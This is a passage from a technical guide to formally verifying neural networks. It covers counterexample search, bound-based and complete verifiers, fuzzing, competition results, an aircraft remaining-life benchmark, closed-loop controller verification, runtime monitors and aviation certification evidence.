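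That limit depends on where the program rounds. If a neuron multiplies 784 inputs by weights and rounds each product to the nearest 1/256, the errors could add up to 784/512, or about 1.5. If it adds the full products and rounds only the sum, the error is at most 1/512. The verifier can widen its bounds by this limit at every layer.

Converting a trained network to fixed point also rounds its weights, which produces a different network. Any proof about the original no longer applies, so the assessor has to verify the converted network. A quick first check is to compare the two on ordinary inputs, as the TensorFuzz experiment did with 32-bit and 16-bit versions.

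### Fuzzing the compiler and the libraries

Before a network runs on a device, a compiler usually rewrites it to make it faster, for example by merging two layers into one, and a library supplies the code for each operation. The compiler and library are ordinary programs with branches, such as separate routines for small and large matrices, so code coverage, which is nearly useless for a network, works on them as it does on other software. A fuzzer can generate small networks with unusual shapes and settings, keep those that reach new code in the compiler or library, and look for crashes. It can also look for wrong results by running each network with and without the compiler's optimisations and comparing the outputs. A difference of 0.000001 may be harmless rounding, but a difference of 0.5 is almost certainly a bug. Finding no bugs doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, and the fuzzer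 can easily miss a fault that affects only one combination of layer, size and processor. It should therefore use the deployed network's layers and sizes on the processor that will run it, and the tester should repeat the run whenever the compiler or library changes.

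## Combining the three methods in an assurance argument

An assessor has limited machine time to check a network against its written properties. A one-second search refutes some properties, while a complete verifier runs for an hour on others without reaching a verdict. The fast methods should therefore run first, with the slow ones kept for properties the fast ones cannot settle.

### An order of work

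1. Search for counterexamples with random samples and a gradient attack.
2. Compute quick bounds, such as CROWN's, for every property that survived the search.
3. Run a complete verifier on whatever is still undecided, first with a short time limit and then with a longer one.
4. Use a solver for specific questions that remain, such as the smallest change that causes a known failure.
5. Fuzz the network for requirements that nobody can write as a formula, such as reading road signs in fog.
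6. Repair the network or restrict its use, then repeat the earlier steps on the new version.

The search for counterexamples comes first because they are usually quick to find and always easy to check. A verifier can never prove a false property, so any time it spends trying is wasted. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN found most counterexamples in about a third of a second and needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. The gap is much wider on image classifiers, where a proof can take many minutes.

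Quick bound calculations then prove the easy properties, and the complete verifier can start from the ranges they produce. The NNV verifier follows much the same order within a single run. It samples inputs to look for a violation, finds a rough enclosure of the outputs, tightens it, and computes the exact set of outputs only if the property is still undecided.

Path-by-path solving comes later because branch and bound can discard many activation patterns at once. Fuzzing for unwritten requirements doesn't depend on the proofs, so it can run on other machines at the same time. Fuzzing is listed late because a campaign that finds no failures supports a weaker claim than a proof, and because counterexamples from the earlier steps make good seeds.

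Retraining usually changes every weight, so earlier proofs no longer apply, even for properties unrelated to the repair. An assessor can sometimes carry a proof over to the new version instead of repeating it. Suppose that, on an input set X, the old version satisfies y ≤ 2, the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, and a verifier proves that the two versions' outputs never differ by more than 0.3. The new version then satisfies y ≤ 2.3 on X. The 2026 competition had 50 instances on "isomorphic" ACAS Xu networks, the VNN-LIB term for networks with the same structure and different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of them and refuted four, so such comparisons are feasible for small networks.

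### How far the cheap steps go

SuperSimple, the minimal competition entry, runs only a gradient attack and CROWN's bounds, so its results show what the first two steps achieve alone. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 46%. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, including at least 1,613 that SuperSimple did not.

Most of the gap is in the proofs (544 to 1,982) rather than the counterexamples (1,007 to 1,182). SuperSimple's totals exclude its 14 faults on the logic-puzzle benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues count separately. At least 13 of these look like false proofs, because they concern formulas that have a solution, the only kind on which a false proof can occur. The 544 proofs include the 31 on that benchmark that were probably right by accident, and 513 remain without them.

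Most of the counterexamples come from one benchmark, safeNLP, where both tools found all 662 violations. SuperSimple has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN found 95 counterexamples and 375 proofs. On the remaining 15, SuperSimple found 81% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (345 against 425) but only 32% as many proofs (383 against 1,189).

| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
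|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

An assessor would have needed a complete verifier for only one of the 150 malware-classifier properties. The lack of any proofs on CIFAR-100 is less informative, because that benchmark excludes properties that are easy to prove.

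SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, so the first step can miss counterexamples. An attack that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence about a network whose supplier might have hidden something.

### Using one method to narrow another

A verifier that runs out of time has often proved the property on part of X, and a search can then concentrate on the rest. In the running example, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 proves Property Q (y ≤ 1.9) wherever x1 is at most 0.9. The remaining strip is 5% of the square and contains all the violations. A random test in the strip has a 51% chance of refuting Q, compared with 2.6% in the whole square, and five such tests have a 97% chance.

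The same division can strengthen a statistical claim. Suppose a verifier has proved a property for 95% of the inputs the network will receive in service, and 100 random tests from the other 5% all pass. By the 3/n rule from the section on fuzzing, the failure rate on that 5% is probably below 3%, so the overall rate is probably below 0.05 × 3% = 0.15%. Random testing alone would need about 2,000 passing tests to support that figure. The 95% has to come from operating data, and any error in it carries over to the result.

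Some tools combine the methods in one program. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, includes Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer, a verifier based on branch and bound, and a check that compares the verifier's bounds with values from sampled runs. The fuzzer adds the property to the network as two fixed layers, one that holds the limits on the inputs and one that tests the output, so every ordinary run of the extended network also checks the property. ACT translates the network and the property into one internal form, which reduces the risk that the fuzzer and the verifier work on different properties. However, a mistake in that translation would cause the same error in both.

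ACT's search also draws on methods that start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. This order saves time only when the property is false, because the verifier must settle every case to prove a true property.

Combining methods did not make ACT a strong falsifier in 2026. On CIFAR-100 it found 14 of the 33 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's plain attack found all 33. On the CORA classifiers ACT found four of the 127 and SuperSimple found 126. ACT found more on ACAS Xu, 46 to SuperSimple's 38. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers despite its built-in check. An assessor who uses a hybrid tool should still run a separate attack and, for important properties, a second verifier.

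### The remaining-life network

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark of three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part. Airlines can use this estimate to service a bearing, a pump or an engine when its condition requires it instead of at fixed intervals. Each network takes a window of readings from several sensors over successive time steps, 400 to 800 numbers in total, and has between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The networks differ in the number of filters and the length of the input, but Collins trained them all on the same data about parts wearing out in flight.

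The benchmark has three types of property:

- *Robustness.* The estimate must stay close to its original value when some readings change. The properties let between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity.* The estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift one way from a given point, by 5% to 20%.
- *If-then.* When the readings lie in stated ranges, the estimate must lie in a stated range too.

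Since the network returns a number, the robustness property has to limit how far that number may move. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a formula for this. For an input X, let Z be any input within 5% of X in every coordinate, and let l_i(X) and u_i(X) be the lowest and highest permitted values of output i. The property holds if

max over Z of g(Z; X) ≤ 0, where g(Z; X) = max over i of max(f_i(Z) − u_i(X), l_i(X) − f_i(Z))

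The function g measures the worst breach of any limit, so if its maximum is negative, the property holds by that margin. In the running example, the input (0.5, 0.2) gives y = 1. If each input varies by up to 5%, both neurons stay on, so y = 2·x1, which runs from 0.95 to 1.05. If the permitted range is 0.9 to 1.1, the maximum of g is −0.05 and the property holds. If the range is 0.97 to 1.03, the maximum is 0.02 and the property fails. A percentage tolerance allows no error when a sensor reads zero, because 5% of zero is zero.

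Robustness and monotonicity are local, so each property covers only inputs near one recorded input. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) reduced the global requirements to a representative set of cases so that existing tools could check them. The engineer therefore has to justify the choice of cases as well as the proofs.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 properties and finding violations of the other 17. α,β-CROWN took about 50 seconds for the whole set, not counting start-up, and nnenum did it without a graphics processor. CORA proved all 45 true properties but returned "unknown" for the 17 false ones. SobolBox's sampling found all 17 violations, so a basic search combined with a bound-based prover would have settled the whole benchmark.

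#### What to do with the 17 violations

The engineer first runs each counterexample on the deployed program, with its own scaling and rounding, to confirm that the estimate breaks the limit. The engineer then sorts the confirmed cases by network and property type, because each type calls for a different response. Ladner and colleagues do not break the 17 down by type, so the engineer has to open the property files.

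When a robustness check finds a violation, the engineer needs to determine whether a sensor could be that wrong. Repeatedly halving the interval between 5% and 40% finds the largest change for which the property still holds. Six rounds of about a second each narrow it down to about half a percentage point. If the sensors are accurate to 1% and the property fails only above 20%, the original requirement was probably stricter than necessary, and the engineer should record why a lower limit is enough, but a failure at 5% is harder to dismiss.

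The seriousness of a monotonicity violation depends on the direction and size of the error. Suppose that stronger vibration indicates more wear, but raising the vibration readings by 10% raises the estimate from 120 flight hours to 121. This violates the property but would hardly affect maintenance. A rise from 120 to 180 hours could leave a failing part in service, whereas an estimate that is too low only means replacing a part too early. The engineer might therefore write a new property that allows a rise of at most two hours and run the verifier again.

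Violating an if-then property may be the most direct sign of a defect, since the property gives the range of correct answers. But its input ranges may combine readings that never occur together, such as a cold engine with the vibration of a hot one. If the counterexample is physically impossible, the input set needs correcting. Otherwise, the engineer should look for similar records in the training data. Finding few or none suggests that the data has a gap, and finding many with the wrong labels suggests that the labels are at fault.

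Some of the 17 will probably remain as real defects. The developers can add examples around them and retrain, but each new example needs a correct remaining life, which may be hard to obtain for an altered record. They should then rerun all 62 instances, since retraining can break any of the 45 that held. They should also generate new instances with the Collins benchmark's script, which draws test points at random and turns them into properties. A different random seed gives cases that were not used in the repair. If some defects persist, the airline can restrict the network to conditions where the properties hold and keep fixed service intervals elsewhere.

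### What aviation authorities ask for

The remaining-life network was also the test case for ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint report that Collins and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published in April 2023. The report reviews the available formal methods, matches them to EASA's objectives for machine learning and applies them to the network. It covers stability, robustness and monotonicity, and how well the tools scale. It uses statistical methods to assess data quality, since a verifier cannot check whether the training records are correct.

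EASA's guidance on machine learning recognises formal methods as one way to show compliance, both during training and when developers check the finished model. In 2024, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe were still working on a common process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In slides from November of that year, Ducoffe places robustness checks within ARP6983 and mentions the absence of unintended functionality as a further aim. ISO/IEC 24029 is a more general international standard on the robustness of neural networks, and its second part, from 2023, covers formal methods. EASA's concept papers are not binding and drafts can change, so a safety document should name the exact edition it follows. The applicant should also agree with the authority in advance on which evidence will count.

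Aircraft software engineers have long guarded against unintended functionality by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which exposes code that matches none. They can't trace a network's weights this way, and a coverage score is no substitute, because an active neuron does not correspond to a requirement. A proof can rule out unintended behaviour only where a property restricts it. The robustness properties, for example, rule out sudden jumps around the chosen records, but not a strange estimate for a type of wear missing from those records.

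Aviation agencies are also evaluating an alternative called Overarching Properties. It gives developers more freedom over the process, but they must show that the written description captures what users need, that the finished product matches the description, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. A verifier helps mainly with showing that the product matches the description, and people still have to judge whether the description is right.

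### A proved network inside an unsafe system

Suppose a cruise controller commands full braking whenever an obstacle is less than 52 metres ahead. A verifier can prove this property for every input, yet the car may still crash. At 30 metres per second, with full braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. If it starts braking 52 metres from a stationary obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at about 70 kilometres per hour. The proof is still correct, because the property covers only the controller's commands and not the car's motion.

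Closed-loop verification includes the physical system that the network controls. The tool starts from a set of possible states, bounds the commands that the network could give in any of them, and computes every state that the system could reach by the next command. It then repeats the calculation from those states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition for such tools. In 2026 four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, and the organisers chose not to rank the tools.

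One benchmark concerns cruise control. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the distance must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 · (speed of the following car)

The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, and the formula requires about 52 metres at first. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, gives a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the tool has to pass a set of states through it 50 times. The error from loose bounds compounds. If each step made the set 5% too wide, the final set would be about 11.5 times as wide as it should be (1.05^50), and the tool might fail to prove a safe system safe.

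CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with polynomial approximations of the car's motion, and it splits the starting states into smaller sets. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats it with a sound calculation, because ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of holding it for 0.1 seconds, so its proofs concern a slightly different system. An assessor would need a reason to believe that the difference is harmless.

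A person in the loop adds more cases. The VerticalCAS benchmark models a system that advises pilots every second whether to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, so each advisory determines which network runs next. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate slightly upwards, slightly downwards or not at all. Over ten such seconds in a row, a proof must cover all 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of choices.

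#### Proving safety for an unlimited time

A designer can also prove safety without following the system step by step, by finding a set of safe states that the system can never leave. Suppose a cart's position must stay between −1 and 1. In each step the controller halves the cart's distance to the centre, and the wind then moves the cart by up to 0.4. From anywhere in the interval, the cart ends up within 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 of the centre, so it stays inside as long as these conditions hold. With gusts of 0.6 it could reach 1.1, and the argument fails.

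Such a claim concerns a single step, so an ordinary network verifier can check it. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition combines the controller, the model of the physical system and a trained safety function into one network. The verifier checks, for every state in a range, that the safe set contains no forbidden state and that the system cannot leave the safe set. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The benchmark includes two safety functions per control task, a first version and a refined one. The even split would be consistent with the first versions failing and the refined ones being proved, but the published totals do not show which instances were proved.

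The competition's drone benchmark uses a weaker model. Its proposers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small trained network so that tools would only have to handle ReLUs. The 68 proofs apply to this learned model, and someone still has to bound how far it departs from the real drone.

The extended track also had a cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance has both a credited proof and a credited counterexample, which the competition's rounding tolerance allows. For a real car, an engineer should treat that property as having no margin and either change the controller or tighten the limit and try again.

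#### Sensors and unfamiliar inputs

The remaining-life network may receive faulty readings that the properties don't cover. For example, if its window holds 40 time steps and one sensor slowly drifts, all 40 readings from that sensor are off, but the robustness properties let at most 16 inputs change. A sensor stuck at one value, or two sensors with swapped cables, would also fall outside the proved set. Engineers need a list of such faults from the people who know the hardware, and can add a property for each fault they can describe with limits on the readings.

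The operational design domain, the set of all operating conditions, raises a similar problem because a box around the recorded data contains many combinations of conditions that never occur. Cong Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* instead proposes the convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains all the points. Verifiers can handle it because a list of linear inequalities describes it.

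The hull can be much tighter than the box. Suppose temperature and vibration, each scaled from 0 to 1, rise together, and the outermost records are (0, 0), (0.6, 0.4), (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.6). The smallest box around them is the unit square, while the hull has an area of 0.2. A counterexample at high temperature and no vibration lies in the box but outside the hull. The hull can still include conditions that never occur, and it can leave out real conditions missing from the data. With hundreds of inputs, it may also need too many inequalities to be practical.

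#### Runtime monitors

A proof covers only the inputs in X, so the running system should check whether each input is in X. A runtime monitor is a small program that does this and switches to a fallback when the check fails. For the remaining-life network, the monitor could compare each reading with its permitted range, and the fallback could be the fixed service interval. The monitor can also check the outputs. If the estimate rises from one flight to the next without any maintenance, something is probably wrong, even if each estimate is plausible on its own.

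Such a monitor is ordinary code with few branches, so established software methods suit it much better than they suit the network. But if it runs once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the system will switch to the fallback about nine times a day, and the crew may start to ignore the alarms. The fallback must also be safe at the moment of the switch. A maintenance planner can always return to fixed intervals, but handing control to a car's driver half a second before a collision doesn't help. The monitor also can't detect a wrong input that lies inside X, such as a plausible reading from a faulty sensor.

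A proof around a recorded test point does not cover new readings, so where decisions are slow, the system could also run the verifier on each new input. The Collins instances took about a second each. That is too long for collision avoidance, but a maintenance planner could easily wait, and an engineer would inspect the part if the proof failed.

### Matching claims to evidence

A safety document should state each claim separately, next to the evidence for it and the doubt that remains. The table gives common examples.

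| Claim | Method able to support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No input in X breaks this property | Sound verifier, ideally with a certificate that a separate program checks | Whether the formula captures the requirement, and whether rounding in the deployed program uses up the margin |
| This input breaks the property | Any search, followed by a run on the deployed program | Whether the input can occur in service |
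| No input on this activation path breaks the property | Symbolic execution with an exact encoding | All the other paths |
| The network fails on fewer than one input in a thousand | About 3,000 labelled random samples from the conditions of use, all passed | Whether those conditions will change |
| A search for failures in fog found none | Fuzzing with realistic fog and a check of the generated images | Fog that the fuzzer did not generate, and the failure rate in service |
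| The retrained network stays within a stated distance of the old one on X | Verifier that compares both networks | Mistakes that both versions share |
| The car keeps its distance for five seconds | Closed-loop verification | Whether the model matches the real car, and starting states outside the set |
| The system never leaves its safe states | Proof that no single step leads out of them | Disturbances stronger than the model allows |
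| The system acts on the network's output only for inputs in X | Tested or verified runtime monitor | Wrong readings inside X, and whether the fallback is safe |

The evidence in every row also applies to only one version of the network, the monitor and the surrounding software. The document should identify each file by a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A reader can then confirm that the network in the product is the one the verifier checked.
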